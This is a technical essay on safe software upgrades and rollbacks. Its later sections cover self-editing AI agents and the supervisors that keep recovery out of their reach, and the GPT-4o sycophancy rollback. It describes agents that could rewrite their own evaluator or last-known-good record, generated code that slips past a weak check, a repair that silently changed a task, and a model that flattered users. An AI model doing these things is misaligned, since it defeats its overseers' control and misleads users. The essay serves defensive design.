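Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems*, describe a case in Cassandra, a database that runs across many machines. Version 4.0 fails to start if the data left by version 3.11.4 uses an old storage option that 4.0 no longer supports, but it writes log files in its own format before it fails. If an administrator then goes back to 3.11.4, that version crashes when it reads those files, so neither version works. A boot counter would have chosen the right version to restore, but the database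 would still have been down.

### When reverting does the damage

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, made a failure worse by removing an update. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US securities regulator, the SEC, Knight installed new trading code in July 2012, but a technician missed one of eight servers. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no field on a stock order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 without deleting it, and a later change had disconnected the counter it used to detect when a stock order was complete.

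On 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept trading continuously. While looking for the cause, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Flagged orders were still arriving, so those servers started running Power Peg too. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, and it eventually lost more than $460 million.

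The old code on Knight's seven servers was the same as before the update, but the flag now meant something else. AWS's rule for changing a format is to update the programs that read it before the programs that write it, and to roll them back in the reverse order. Following this rule would have helped Knight, because it would have had to stop setting the flag before removing the code that handled its new meaning.

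AWS has found that the most common reason a deployment can't be rolled back is a change to a protocol, the formats and rules programs use to exchange data. The change can be as small as one number. Suppose servers send each other a heartbeat signal every five seconds and close any connection that stays silent for longer. If a new version sends the signal every ten seconds, the old servers will close connections to healthy new ones for as long as both versions are running.

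### One change of format in two releases

An update is safe to undo if the old and new versions can each read what the other has written. A group of servers needs this even during the update. AWS does this by splitting a format change into two releases. In its example, servers store records as XML and their owner wants to switch to JSON, another text format.

| Release | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
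| 1 | XML | XML |
| 2, "Prepare" | XML and JSON | XML |
| 3, "Activate" | XML and JSON | JSON |

These abilities determine which releases can run together and which can replace each other:

| Situation | Safe? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 run together | Yes | Both write only XML |
| 2 and 3 run together | Yes | Both read both formats |
| 1 and 3 run together | No | 1 can't read what 3 writes |
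| Back from 2 to 1, before 3 has run | Yes | No JSON exists yet |
| Back from 3 to 2 | Yes | 2 can read the JSON that 3 left |
| Back from 3 to 1 | No | 1 can't read that JSON |
| Back from 3 to 2, and later to 1 | No | The JSON is still there |

As the last row shows, going back from release 2 to release 1 is safe only while no JSON exists. Once release 3 has written a single JSON record, running release 2 for another month doesn't remove it. AWS therefore usually waits a few days between releases 2 and 3, until it is confident that it won't need release 1 again.

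It also checks that every server has release 2 before it sends out release 3. Many deployment tools report success when some minimum number of servers are healthy, which isn't enough here. If 99 servers out of 100 have release 2, the last one will fail on every JSON record it reads.

A later release can stop reading XML only after a program has rewritten all the old records, a step AWS calls backfilling. Waiting for ordinary updates to convert the records is not enough. Kubernetes' *Storage Versions* explains that a stored object keeps its old format until something updates it, which may never happen.

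A change that only adds a field doesn't need two releases if the old version can ignore the unknown field and write it back when it updates the record. An old version that doesn't write the field back would silently erase the new data.

The two-release method suits the gateway, which has only one older version to fall back to. Suppose version 43 reads both the old and new formats for stored readings, and version 44 starts writing the new one. If 44 fails its trial, the gateway returns to 43, which can read whatever 44 wrote. But a gateway that has been switched off for a year may still be on version 41. If the server sends it straight to 44 and the trial fails, the gateway will return to a version that can't read the readings 44 wrote, so the server should make it commit 43 first.

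The supervisor can check whether the old program is able to read the data if the data file includes a format version number. Version 3.6 of etcd, the database in which Kubernetes keeps its records, stores such a number. Google's *Empowering etcd Reliability* (2024) says that etcd also tracks which release introduced each field, and that a separate tool can convert the data when an administrator skips a release. The check works only if developers change the number whenever they change the format. Zhang and colleagues found a bug in Kafka, a system for passing messages between programs, that occurred because developers had changed a format without changing its number.

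If the gateway must return to a version that can't read the current data, the supervisor can move that data aside and start the old version with an empty store. The gateway then keeps working, and a later version can recover the readings.

### New code with the old behavior

A single release can contain both steps if a setting controls when the new behavior begins. Google's managed Kubernetes service, GKE, offers this for the control plane, the central programs that run a cluster. According to Fan and Zhou's *Introducing two-step control plane minor upgrades with rollback safety*, GKE first installs the new programs but has them behave like the previous version. Administrators can roll back during this stage, which lasts between six hours and seven days. GKE then turns on the new features, and administrators can no longer roll back. Kubernetes' *KEP-4330*, the proposal behind the method,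 covers storage formats as well as features, so the new programs can keep writing data the old ones understand.

Separating the steps also makes faults easier to trace, because a fault that appears in the first stage must come from the new code and not from a new feature. However, the features themselves are never tried while the upgrade can still be reversed. GKE also completes the upgrade automatically if nobody acts before the time runs out. That may suit a cluster with administrators, but the gateway needs the opposite default.

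AWS took a different approach for its own Kubernetes service, EKS. Since July 2026, administrators have been able to roll the control plane back one version within a week of an upgrade, according to InfoQ's *Amazon EKS Adds Kubernetes Version Rollback Within 7 Days of an Upgrade* (2026). The new features are on from the start, so a rollback can leave data that the old version doesn't support. AWS's *Roll back a cluster to a previous Kubernetes version* lists automatic checks for such data. Administrators can override these checks, but the incompatible items then stay in the database. AWS's *Best Practices for Cluster Version Rollback* recommends avoiding features that only the new version has during that week, because administrators must remove anything that uses them before rolling back.

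An AWS engineer quoted by InfoQ says that teams often put off upgrades, and so miss security patches, because they doubt they could recover from a bad upgrade. Both services address this problem.

Routine maintenance can also make rollback impossible. Kafka's users can move their cluster's metadata from a separate program, ZooKeeper, into Kafka itself, and can switch back during the move. Apache Kafka's *KIP-1362* reports that if a machine fails during the move and an administrator prepares a replacement with the standard tool, the tool writes a newer format that prevents switching back. The administrator gets no warning and finds out only when trying to switch back. *KIP-1362* proposes an option that makes the tool write the older format.

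### Rolling back on purpose

The way to find such problems early is to revert a version that works. AWS calls this upgrade-downgrade testing, and runs it in a test environment with continuous simulated traffic:

1. Engineers install the new version on about half the servers, so that both versions run together.
2. They install it on the rest.
3. They go back to the old version in the same stages.

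Each stage lasts long enough for every operation and scheduled job to run at least once. AWS has learned from tests that passed despite a conflict between two versions, because the versions never ran together in the test environment. One environment had a single server for each service, and another updated all its servers at once to save time.

DynamoDB's engineers run upgrade and downgrade tests on each component before every deployment. They roll the software back and then run functional tests, because the state after a rollback may differ from the state before the upgrade. A test that ends when the old version starts would miss that difference.

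The gateway's developers should also test reinstalling the new version after the rollback, since the controller may give a rejected version a second trial. Version 42 would then start with data that it had converted earlier and that version 41 had since added to. Tests of only the first upgrade and the rollback would not cover this mixture.

### What causes upgrade failures

Zhang and colleagues studied 123 upgrade failures reported in eight widely used distributed systems, including Cassandra, Kafka and the file system HDFS. They searched the projects' bug reports for the word "upgrade" and excluded faults that would also occur in a fresh installation of the new version.

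In 63% of the failures, one version could not correctly use what another had produced. Stored data was at fault in 60% of those cases and network messages in 40%. In about two thirds of those cases, a version couldn't parse the data, and in the rest it parsed the data but misinterpreted or mishandled it. Another 33% of the failures came from clashes between the upgrade procedure and normal operation. In HDFS, for example, a client waited 30 seconds for a restarting server and then treated it as permanently bad. That was long enough for an ordinary restart but not for an upgrade. Settings and software libraries caused the remaining few failures.

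Two thirds of these failures affected all or most users, compared with 24% in an earlier study of failures in general. Of the 112 bugs that could be dated, developers had caught only 42 before release.

The study measures upgrade failures, so it doesn't show how often a rollback would have failed. Zhang and colleagues note that people who recovered from a bad upgrade by rolling back may never have reported it, so the sample may overrepresent harder cases. Two systems, Cassandra and HDFS, accounted for 82 of the 123 failures.

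Many of these failures seem practical to test for, since nearly 90% needed no special timing, none needed more than three machines, and over 80% could occur between consecutive versions. Zhang and colleagues built a tool that runs a project's existing tests across an upgrade. It found 20 previously unknown failures in four systems, but reproduced only five of the 15 known failures they tried from their sample.

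Some failures occur only with unusual data. *UpFuzz* (Han, P C and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in Cassandra where a request for one row returned two after an upgrade, but only if somebody had deleted the table's last column and the row ended exactly at the edge of a storage block. The paper's tool generates random tests and runs the slow upgrade step only on those that leave unusual data behind. It found 15 previously unknown format bugs in Cassandra, HBase and HDFS, four of which lost or corrupted data.

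The gateway's developers could get some of the same benefit by testing with copies of real data. A gateway that has run for five years, through a dozen versions and several replaced sensors, holds combinations of data that a new test device doesn't.

### Holding back what can't be undone

A candidate that delays irreversible changes until after the commit can do little lasting damage before then. Android therefore checks a new system before starting application services, but it originally ran this check too late. Bao explains in *DO NOT MERGE Start update_verifier early in late-fs* that some phones fell back to the old slot and then couldn't start, because the new version had already opened the user's data and upgraded a stored encryption key to a form the old version couldn't use.

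Bao moved the check to before the phone opens that data. Because the list of blocks to check was stored with the data, the phone could now do only a minimal read before it marked the start successful, which made the trial a weaker test.

Android 10 added User Data Checkpoint, which undoes changes to the user's data if an update fails. Some file systems can return to an earlier state by themselves. For the others, Android adds a layer that copies old contents into free space before anything overwrites them.

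The phone commits the checkpoint before it saves any photos, text messages or receipts for data from a server. The receipts matter because a server may delete its copy of a message once the phone has confirmed it, and a restore would then destroy the only copy left. Android also postpones deleting encryption keys until the commit, since a restored file is useless without its key.

The gateway should likewise wait for the commit before it deletes old readings, replaces its certificate or updates its sensors' software. It can't postpone forwarding readings, though, because the trial has to test that work.

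### Snapshots and compensating actions

A checkpoint is a kind of snapshot, a saved state that the device can restore in place of the current one. Restoring it undoes changes that nobody has listed or noticed, but also erases wanted changes made since it was saved. Android's restore discards every change to the user's data since the first restart into the new version. If the gateway has 50 sensors that each report once a minute, restoring a snapshot at the end of a 114-hour trial would erase 342,000 readings.

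The gateway can avoid most of that loss by also writing each raw reading to a separate log that the snapshot doesn't cover, in a format both versions can read. After a restore, version 41 can process the log again. It must skip readings the server already has, so each reading needs an identifier.

Restoring a snapshot doesn't change anything outside the device. If version 42 set a sensor to report once an hour instead of once a minute, the sensor will keep doing so after the restore. The supervisor has to send a compensating action, a new command that repairs the effect of an earlier one, so the gateway saves the sensor's old setting before it sends the new one. After a revert, the supervisor sends the saved settings back in order from newest to oldest.

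The power may fail between the log entry and the command, so the supervisor can't be sure the sensor received the command. Each repair must therefore be harmless if it is unnecessary. For example, the supervisor can send "report every 60 seconds" but not "report 60 times as often", which would change a setting that was already correct. A technician may also have changed the setting since, so the supervisor should restore the old value only if the sensor still has the value that 42 set.

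Even a complete set of repairs may not restore the original situation. Knight ended the 45 minutes with about $3.5 billion of stocks it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it didn't own. It could close those positions, but only at market prices. Its later trades also couldn't change the prices at which other investors had already bought and sold, which Knight's orders had moved by more than ten percent for 37 of the stocks.

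Stopping the orders was therefore more urgent than choosing the right version. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for when staff should disconnect a faulty system from the market. If the gateway controlled a pump, its supervisor would need a way to stop commands to the pump that didn't depend on choosing between versions 41 and 42.

### When to fix forward

Sometimes it's better to leave a faulty version running until a repaired one can replace it, which engineers call fixing forward. This makes the most sense when the fault is limited and understood, and the old version either can't read the current data or has a security hole that attackers are using.

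Suppose the gateway committed version 44 a week ago, and 44 loses the readings from one of its 50 sensors. If reverting would cost a week of readings from every sensor, it would lose 350 sensor-days of data. Fixing forward loses one sensor-day for each day the repair takes, so it's the better choice unless the repair takes almost a year. If 44 lost the readings from all 50 sensors, the two choices would be equal at seven days:

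break-even time = loss from reverting / further loss per day

The estimated repair time has to include failed attempts. If each attempt takes five days and has a 50% chance of working, a working repair takes ten days on average, so reverting is better in the second case.

A rushed repair is more likely to fail. Zhang and colleagues recall that a leap-day bug took Azure down on 29 February 2012. Developers rushed out an update that was incompatible with a network component, causing a second outage that lasted three hours. According to Fan and Zhou, before GKE offered rollback, its customers also had to find and fix faults under pressure in partly upgraded clusters.

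Fixing forward also depends on a working updater and on somebody to write the repair. Neither is guaranteed during a trial, so the gateway should revert. The two-release method and delaying irreversible work keep reverting easy. After the commit, the case for fixing forward grows each day as more data accumulates in the new format, and the developers should decide which to do.

The developers can often combine the two. If version 44's new features are at fault but its data format is sound, they can change version 43, which already reads both formats, to write the new one, and publish the result as version 45. This restores the gateway's working behavior and keeps its readings. Version 45 still needs a full trial, because nobody has run that combination before.

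## Keeping recovery outside what an AI agent can edit

The gateway's controller is sure to stop only if version 42 can't write to the stored records. An ordinary program wouldn't normally change them. An AI agent might, because a language model chooses its actions step by step, and many agents can edit files and run commands. If an agent can edit its own code, it can write version 42, request its installation and change the program that evaluates it.

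Suppose the gateway runs an agent that diagnoses faulty sensors. While running version 41 of its own code, the agent writes version 42, which crashes. *EXO* (Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues, 2026) describes two dangers in this arrangement. The first, called fate-sharing, is that the agent and the logic it would use to repair itself are the same program, so one faulty edit can disable both. The second is that an edit can also erase the agent's memory, its unfinished work and the record of what it has tried. If someone restarted the agent after such an edit, it would have no evidence of its mistake.

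### What the agent can edit

The harness is the code and settings around the model. It assembles the text the model receives and carries out the actions the model chooses. Krentsel and colleagues include in the harness the agent's tools, prompts, method of storing and finding memories, and connections to other services. The harness also contains the procedure for deciding when and how the agent changes itself, so the agent can edit that too.

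For example, the gateway's agent might find that most of a sensor log is irrelevant. Without changing the model, it could write a tool that returns only the error lines, then change the harness to leave the full log out of the model's input.

*A primer on self-improving agent harnesses*, from bdtechtalks, describes HarnessX, a system that can edit an agent's harness and also train its model further. Further training changes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in earlier training. Harness edits alone improved HarnessX's benchmark results by 14.5% on average, and training the model as well added 4.7%.

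An owner can undo a change to an agent's harness or to its model's weights by restoring a saved copy. Harness edits are easier to inspect, because comparing two versions shows which lines changed, while comparing two sets of weights reveals little about how the model will behave. If the agent uses a model on another company's servers, that company may replace the model at any time. The agent's last-known-good record should therefore name the model as well as the harness version.

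### How Exo divides the agent

Exo is an open-source system for running agents that edit their own harnesses. It puts everything the agent may edit into a program called the executor. A separate, protected layer holds the agent's history, saved files and credentials, as well as the controls for its sandbox, the isolated environment where it works. This layer also contains the guardian, a program that determines whether a new executor takes effect.

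The division follows the exokernel, a 1995 operating-system design that protects a computer's resources but lets programs choose how to use them. In Exo, the protected layer keeps every message, and the executor selects which ones the model receives.

An edit goes through these steps:

1. Exo makes the executor's source code available in the sandbox, where the agent can change it with its ordinary editing tools.
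2. The agent writes version 42 and requests a replacement.
3. The guardian, which runs independently of the executor, builds version 42, meaning that it turns the source code into a program that can run.
4. If the build succeeds, the guardian activates 42, and the agent continues the same task. If the build fails, 41 keeps running.

Exo records the request and its outcome in the history.

Krentsel and colleagues call the protected layer minimal because it makes few choices about how the agent works, but it has about 20,000 lines of code, compared with about 1,000 in the starting executor. The agent can't fix bugs in the protected layer, so that layer needs an ordinary updater with its own fallback.

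### The two rules

Krentsel and colleagues write the state of the system at step t as

sₜ = (dₜ, eₜ, πₜ)

where d is the stored data, e is the contents of the sandbox and π is the active executor. Each time the executor requests an operation a, the protected layer K applies it:

sₜ₊₁ = K(sₜ, aₜ)

The storage rule concerns the history H, which is part of the stored data:

H(dₜ) ≼ H(dₜ₊₁)

The symbol ≼ means "is a prefix of", so each history must begin with the whole of the previous one. If the history is "edit, build, crash", it can become "edit, build, crash, revert" but never "edit, build, revert". The agent may change its memories and other saved files, but Exo keeps their earlier versions.

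The replacement rule uses the guardian G, which returns 1 to accept a new executor π′ and 0 to refuse it:

πₜ₊₁ = π′ if G(sₜ, π′) = 1, and πₜ otherwise

The proof that the history survives is by induction. The history starts intact, and every operation on it goes through K, which allows only operations that preserve existing records. So if the history is intact after one step, it is also intact after the next. It therefore stays intact after any number of steps, however badly the agent edits its executor.

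The same reasoning applies to the guardian. If the first executor has some property, and the guardian accepts only executors with that property, then every executor has it when it is installed. Exo's default guardian checks only whether the code builds, so the only guarantee is that each executor builds when it is installed.

Both arguments assume that the agent can't edit K or bypass it. An agent that could write directly to the disk where Exo keeps its history could erase that history. Krentsel and colleagues warn that Exo's development configuration leaves much of the system writable and doesn't enforce these restrictions, so developers experimenting with it don't have the guarantee. On the gateway, the agent would have to run under an account without administrator rights or permission to write to the boot records. Otherwise, it could change the last-known-good record to 42 with a single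 command.

### What self-editing saves

Krentsel and colleagues tested whether these edits are worth making. They first compared Exo with two coding agents, Codex and Pi, in a game environment based on the online role-playing game RuneScape. All three used the same model. The table shows what each spent on the model.

| Task | Exo | Codex | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train all combat skills to the maximum | $3.71 | $7.26 | $7.95 |
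| The same task again on a new account | $1.92 | $6.87 | $10.89 |
| Craft a difficult piece of armor | $2.99 | $3.90 | $3.41 |
| The same task again on a new account | $0.88 | $1.89 | $1.61 |
| Complete quests, per quest point | $0.28 | $0.24 | $0.21 |

The quest figures are averages of three runs, and each of the other figures comes from one run. In the repeated tasks, all three agents kept their history and files, and Exo also kept its edits.

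Ten minutes into the first combat task, Exo had spent $0.31, compared with $0.12 for Codex and $0.16 for Pi, largely because it was building tools. One of these tools replaced many separate model decisions by fighting for 180 seconds at a time and stopping if the character's health was low. Exo's total fell below Pi's after 25 minutes and below Codex's after 86.

Exo had little chance to recover such costs on quests, because each quest has different steps and happens only once. It spent 17% more per point than Codex and 33% more than Pi.

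Codex and Pi differ from Exo in many ways besides self-editing, so a second set of experiments is more informative. It compared Exo with a version of the same starting executor that could not edit itself. On AppWorld, a set of requests involving everyday apps, each agent practiced on 50 tasks with feedback and then attempted 100 variants without feedback. Both passed 96.9% of the variants, but Exo cost $0.141 per variant and the fixed version cost $0.359. Including practice, the totals were $32.70 for Exo and $57.36 for the fixed version.

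SREGym, which tests the diagnosis of faults in running services, is closer to the gateway's work. Exo's median diagnosis time there was 53 seconds, against 81 for the fixed version, and its cost per incident was 35% lower. On a series of coding problems, it saved 14%.

The benefit depends on the model. When Krentsel and colleagues repeated the AppWorld test with gpt-5-mini, a weaker model, Exo made few edits and never reused its new tools on the later tasks. Its costs and pass rates were similar to the fixed version's.

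These experiments are a good reason to let an agent edit itself when its work is repetitive, such as diagnosing the same 50 sensors. They measure cost, speed and correctness, but not how often an edit disables the agent or how well it recovers.

### What happens after activation

Most parts of an ordinary updater have a counterpart in Exo, but only up to the moment when the new version starts.

| Ordinary updater | Exo by default |
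|---|---|
| Candidate | The edited executor |
| Update request | The agent's request to replace its executor |
| Check before activation | The guardian's build check |
| Old version in the other slot | Earlier versions of the executor's code |
| Bad-version list | Outcomes in the history, which the build check doesn't use |
| Probe window | None |
| Consecutive-pass threshold | None |
| Automatic reversion after activation | None |

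In the replacement rule, activating a version also commits it, because the single value π is both the running version and the accepted one. The "current version" field that caused a gateway to lose its record of version 41 had the same problem. Exo keeps version 41's code, so somebody can restore it, but the rule has no separate value for the last version that worked.

Suppose the guardian activates version 42, which builds correctly but crashes whenever it calls the model. The history and version 41's code are intact, but only a working executor can request a rollback. The guardian therefore receives no request, and the agent stays down until somebody intervenes.

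Krentsel and colleagues acknowledge that this limit applies when an executor hangs. Recovery then requires an independent authority that can stop the executor and activate a fallback. In an ordinary updater, that authority is the supervisor.

| | Guardian | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| When it acts | Before activation, on request | After activation, without a request |
| What it examines | Whether the candidate builds | How the candidate behaves |
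| What it can do | Accept or refuse the candidate | Stop, restart or revert the candidate |
| What it can miss | Code that builds and then fails | Harm that occurs before a probe fails |

An agent that edits its own code needs both the guardian, to prevent a restart into code that could never run, and the supervisor, to deal with code that runs badly.

To add a supervisor, Exo's protected layer would have to store another value, g, for the last-known-good executor. While π and g differ, the executor is on trial, and two more rules apply:

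gₜ₊₁ = πₜ if the trial succeeds

πₜ₊₁ = gₜ if the trial fails or reaches its deadline

The gateway's complete controller already works this way, so it could accept replacement requests from the agent instead of the server. The probes and thresholds would also have to be in the protected layer, or the agent could make its own trial easier to pass.

Reverting should not depend on the guardian either. Exo restores an old executor by sending its code through the guardian again. If the build needs a software package that has since disappeared, version 41 could fail a check it passed a month ago. The supervisor should keep the finished program as well as its source code, so that it can start the old version without rebuilding it.

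Frequent edits also make a 114-hour trial for each one impossible. Exo changed itself 16 times during the first combat task, which took hours. The supervisor could make the agent combine its edits into one candidate, or measure the trial in completed tasks instead of hours. Krentsel and colleagues suggest stricter guardians that would have another model review an edit, try it in a copy of the environment or ask a person to approve it, but they leave these to future work. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026), each rule an agent writes stays provisional until past or new tasks support it.

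*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) describes the part that Exo lacks, using robots and other agents with bodies as its case study. After activation, a monitor tracks the new version's recent success rate, its anomalies and how often somebody has to intervene. If a figure crosses its threshold, a separate controller can restore the previous version. The controller can remove the failed version from use or keep it for tests outside real work.

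An owner can restore Exo's executor, stored data and sandbox separately, so the agent can return to old code and still have the record of what went wrong. But a snapshot made with Docker, a common tool for isolating programs, omits the memory of running processes and any source code that the sandbox uses from the host machine. As on the gateway, restoring a snapshot does not undo outside effects such as sent messages.

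### A supervisor that keeps trying

*Wactorz* (Kasnesis, Toumanidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with the opposite strengths. It runs agents for months at a time on small computers near sensors and cameras. A user describes a task in ordinary language, a model writes a Python program for it, and a supervisor keeps the program running.

If one agent crashes, the supervisor restarts only that agent and restores its saved data. After repeated crashes, it lengthens the delay before each restart to minutes and eventually to an hour, but it never stops retrying, because the cause may be a temporary outage.

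If code doesn't compile, however, Wactorz reports it to the user and doesn't restart it, because waiting can't fix it. The gateway's supervisor could likewise reject version 42 immediately if that version can't be loaded.

When an agent's code keeps failing while it runs, Wactorz sends the code and the error message to the model for repair. It then saves the repaired code in the registry it uses to restart agents after a reboot. In a recorded demonstration, a user asked for a counter that would divide by zero when it reached ten. The counter failed three times in four seconds, the model removed the division, and the count continued at 11.

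The agent was running again, but it no longer did what the user had asked. A probe that checked only whether the agent was running would have passed it. Kasnesis and colleagues write that "a repair restores liveness, not intent," and they leave it to the operator to judge whether the repaired code is right. They report only this one run and don't measure how often repairs succeed.

Wactorz is stricter with the trained models its agents use, such as one that detects faults in sensor readings. A new model can run beside the old one on the same inputs while Wactorz does not act on the new model's results. Before the new model takes over, an owner can require a minimum number of days, labeled examples and a minimum improvement over the old one. Repaired agent code gets no comparable trial, even though it can do more damage.

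Wactorz's supervisor is also less separate from its agents than Exo's guardian is. On the main machine, all agents share one process and have the same privileges. Wactorz checks generated code for forbidden operations, such as deleting files, but Kasnesis and colleagues say this check is "not a sandbox" and code can get around it. An agent could therefore interfere with its supervisor. Owners can avoid this by running generated agents in a separate container that holds none of the main machine's credentials. When an agent moves between machines, Wactorz restarts it from the main machine's copy of the code, never from code the other machine sends back.

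### When an update stops its own updater

An agent can lose its means of recovery even if it never edits its own code. OpenClaw, a widely used personal AI agent, connects to messaging apps through a central program. OpenClaw's developers write the updates to this program, but the program can install them itself.

*My Auto-Update Killed the Agent It Was Supposed to Upgrade*, by Agent Paaru, describes an OpenClaw agent that twice stopped replying after an automatic update. According to the logs, the service stopped during an update, recorded that the update had failed, and stayed off until someone started it by hand hours later. Systemd was set to always restart the service, but that setting doesn't apply when a program stops the service through systemd.

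This is one operator's anecdote, and it isn't clear from the logs which step failed last. Agent Paaru attributes the failure to the update stopping the program carrying it out, which left nothing to finish the job. The operator turned off automatic updates and concluded that an updater needs a "truly external" supervisor.

OpenClaw had a related fault, according to *fix(update): prevent gateway crash loop after failed self-update* in its code history. Its central program restarted after every attempted update, even a failed one, so it could start from half-installed files and crash repeatedly until somebody repaired it. The fix made it restart only after a successful update.

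### How widely used agents update now

OpenClaw has since moved the update work out of the running program. Its *How an update runs* describes a separate helper that starts the new version in a temporary directory, with copies of the settings and databases, while the old version continues to serve users. The new version has five minutes to report that it is ready. The helper stops the old version and activates the new one only after receiving that report.

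The helper next runs 12 health probes, confirms that the expected version is running, and checks that plugins and messaging channels work. If these checks fail, it can restore the previous version, which must pass its own checks before the helper reports a successful rollback. None of the checks calls the AI model, so an outage at the model's provider can't make a good update fail. However, an update that broke only the code for calling the model might pass.

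According to OpenClaw's *Rollback and recovery*, the updater doesn't roll back if the new version has changed the format of an existing database or somebody has edited the settings since activation, because restoring the old program could do further damage. Instead, it lets an AI agent try to repair the new version, for up to three turns and ten minutes in total. After each turn, the updater repeats its own checks rather than relying on the agent's report of success. The agent isn't allowed to restart the service or start a rollback. However, the updater takes no snapshot before a repair, so a failed attempt can leave new damage.

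Automatic updates are off by default, according to OpenClaw's *Automatic updates*, and require a service manager, such as systemd, that can restart the program. After rolling back to an older version, a person has to set a switch to stop the updater from reinstalling the newer one. The switch blocks every automatic update, whereas a bad-version list would block only the version that failed.

OpenClaw's trial is shorter than the gateway's, but a long trial would be hard to fit between releases. *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (Rudolph, 2026) reports 106 releases in 230 days before version 2.0, or about one every 52 hours. At that rate, two more versions would arrive during each 114-hour trial.

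Hermes Agent, another personal agent, has a simpler check. Nous Research's *Updating & Uninstalling* says that after downloading new code, the updater compiles the nine files that every Hermes command needs at startup. If any of them fails to compile, the updater restores the previous code. Like Exo's build check, this catches a damaged file but not a program that starts and then malfunctions.

When a user requests an update by chat, the update first moves into a separate group of processes so that it keeps running after the agent stops. The updater also records which programs it is about to stop. If the update fails partway, the next Hermes command restarts them. On an unstaffed gateway, nobody would type that command, so the owner would have to schedule it.

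Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, downloads new versions in the background and installs each one beside the old ones. The new version takes effect the next time the user starts the program. The installer keeps the two newest versions and any other version still in use. Anthropic's instructions describe no trial period after a new version starts and no automatic rollback. Users can choose a "stable" channel, which is typically about a week behind and skips releases with major faults, so users on the faster channel in effect test each version first. This design suits a program whose user is present and can install an older version if the new one fails.

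The separate helpers in OpenClaw and Hermes solve only part of the problem Exo addresses. A helper in its own process keeps running when the agent stops, but an agent that can run commands under the same user account may still be able to edit the helper's code or delete the saved copy of the old version. Agent Paaru's service ran under an ordinary user account, so a separate process alone would not have protected its files. On the gateway, the supervisor, its records and the copy of version 41 should belong to a different account. The agent should be able to read them, so it can learn from failed versions, but not change them.

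## Testing and undoing an agent's changes to itself

A separate account protects the supervisor and version 41 from the agent, but the supervisor reverts only when a probe fails. If an edit makes the agent's judgment worse, version 42 may start normally, answer quickly and pass every probe described in the earlier sections.

### A model that passed its tests

OpenAI had this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. Developers made the change, rather than the model itself, but they had to test for the same kind of harm. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please users. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

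| Check before launch | Outcome | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared test questions | Generally good | No test that could block a launch measured sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Did not stop the launch | They dealt mostly with harm by malicious users |
| A/B test, which gave the update to a small group of users | Those users seemed to like it | Ratings and usage figures didn't show sycophancy in enough detail |
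| Conversations with expert testers | Some felt the behavior was slightly off | Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy |

OpenAI had to weigh good measurements against the testers' vague doubts. It launched the update, and later called that the wrong decision.

The A/B test was weak evidence because it counted users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had also used for a new reward in training. Those ratings can favor agreeable answers, so an overly agreeable model could do well in both training and the test. The update also combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, and OpenAI suspects that together they weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check.

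The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it quickly reduced the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the old version back first, and The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that paying users were due to follow later on Tuesday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

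The gateway's supervisor could also quickly stop the agent from acting on version 42's diagnoses if they began to look unreliable. The agent would keep recording them while the supervisor decided whether to revert.

OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to block launches over behavior problems even when the measurements look good. That rule could have stopped this update, but it will sometimes hold back a good one because a tester misjudged it.

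### Measuring outcomes instead of approval

In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The gateway's agent could fail in the same way. Suppose version 42 tends to agree with the technician's first guess about which sensor is broken. Technicians would rate its reports highly, and the error would appear only when they replaced a sensor and found nothing wrong with the old one. The probe should therefore measure whether the diagnosis was right, even though this won't be known until days later.

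Small changes in judgment also take many cases to detect. Suppose version 41 gets 90% of its diagnoses right and version 42 gets 85%. With a 5% chance of a false alarm, the supervisor needs about 540 diagnoses from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At five faults a day, each version needs 108 days to produce that many.

Running both versions on the same stored cases requires fewer cases, because only those where the results differ affect the comparison. If version 42 is wrong where version 41 was right in 6% of cases, and right where version 41 was wrong in 1%, about 170 cases are enough. The supervisor could run them in an afternoon if technicians had already established the right answers.

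### Replaying old cases before keeping a rule

*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* describes a gate built around such replays. The agent in this system writes rules for itself in plain language, such as an instruction to check a file's path before deleting it. Its model's weights don't change, so removing a rule is simple. A rule goes through these steps:

1. A separate service scores the agent's work from 0 to 1. It raises an alarm if the best score is below 0.5 and hasn't risen meaningfully for ten steps, or if a score falls more than 0.15 below the best so far.
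2. If a more detailed check confirms a failure, the service stores the session as a case to replay.
3. The agent reads about the failure and writes a rule, which takes effect provisionally.
4. The gate replays up to three similar failures and up to two protected cases, which include work that the agent previously did well.
5. The gate keeps the rule if it raises the relevant score by at least 0.05 in one of the failures and lowers no score in any replayed case by 0.05 or more.

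Across 16 runs with four models, agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the gate kept 1,244. Replays led the gate to reject 383 rules. Of these, 172 hadn't fixed the failure they were written for. The other 211 had fixed it but damaged something that worked before, so a gate that tested only the original failure would have kept them.

The true number of harmful rules may be higher, because the gate checks at most two protected cases. Some of the 211 may be harmless, because an agent's behavior varies between runs. The experiments didn't measure how often a second replay would give the same verdict.

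When the gate can't replay a case, it checks the next three sessions instead. It keeps the rule if the failure stops or becomes at least five percentage points less frequent. If it has no record of the earlier failure rate, it uses 100%, so one session without the failure is enough. A useless rule for a failure that affects half of all sessions would therefore pass 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). The gate rejected no rules in four runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks that it couldn't replay.

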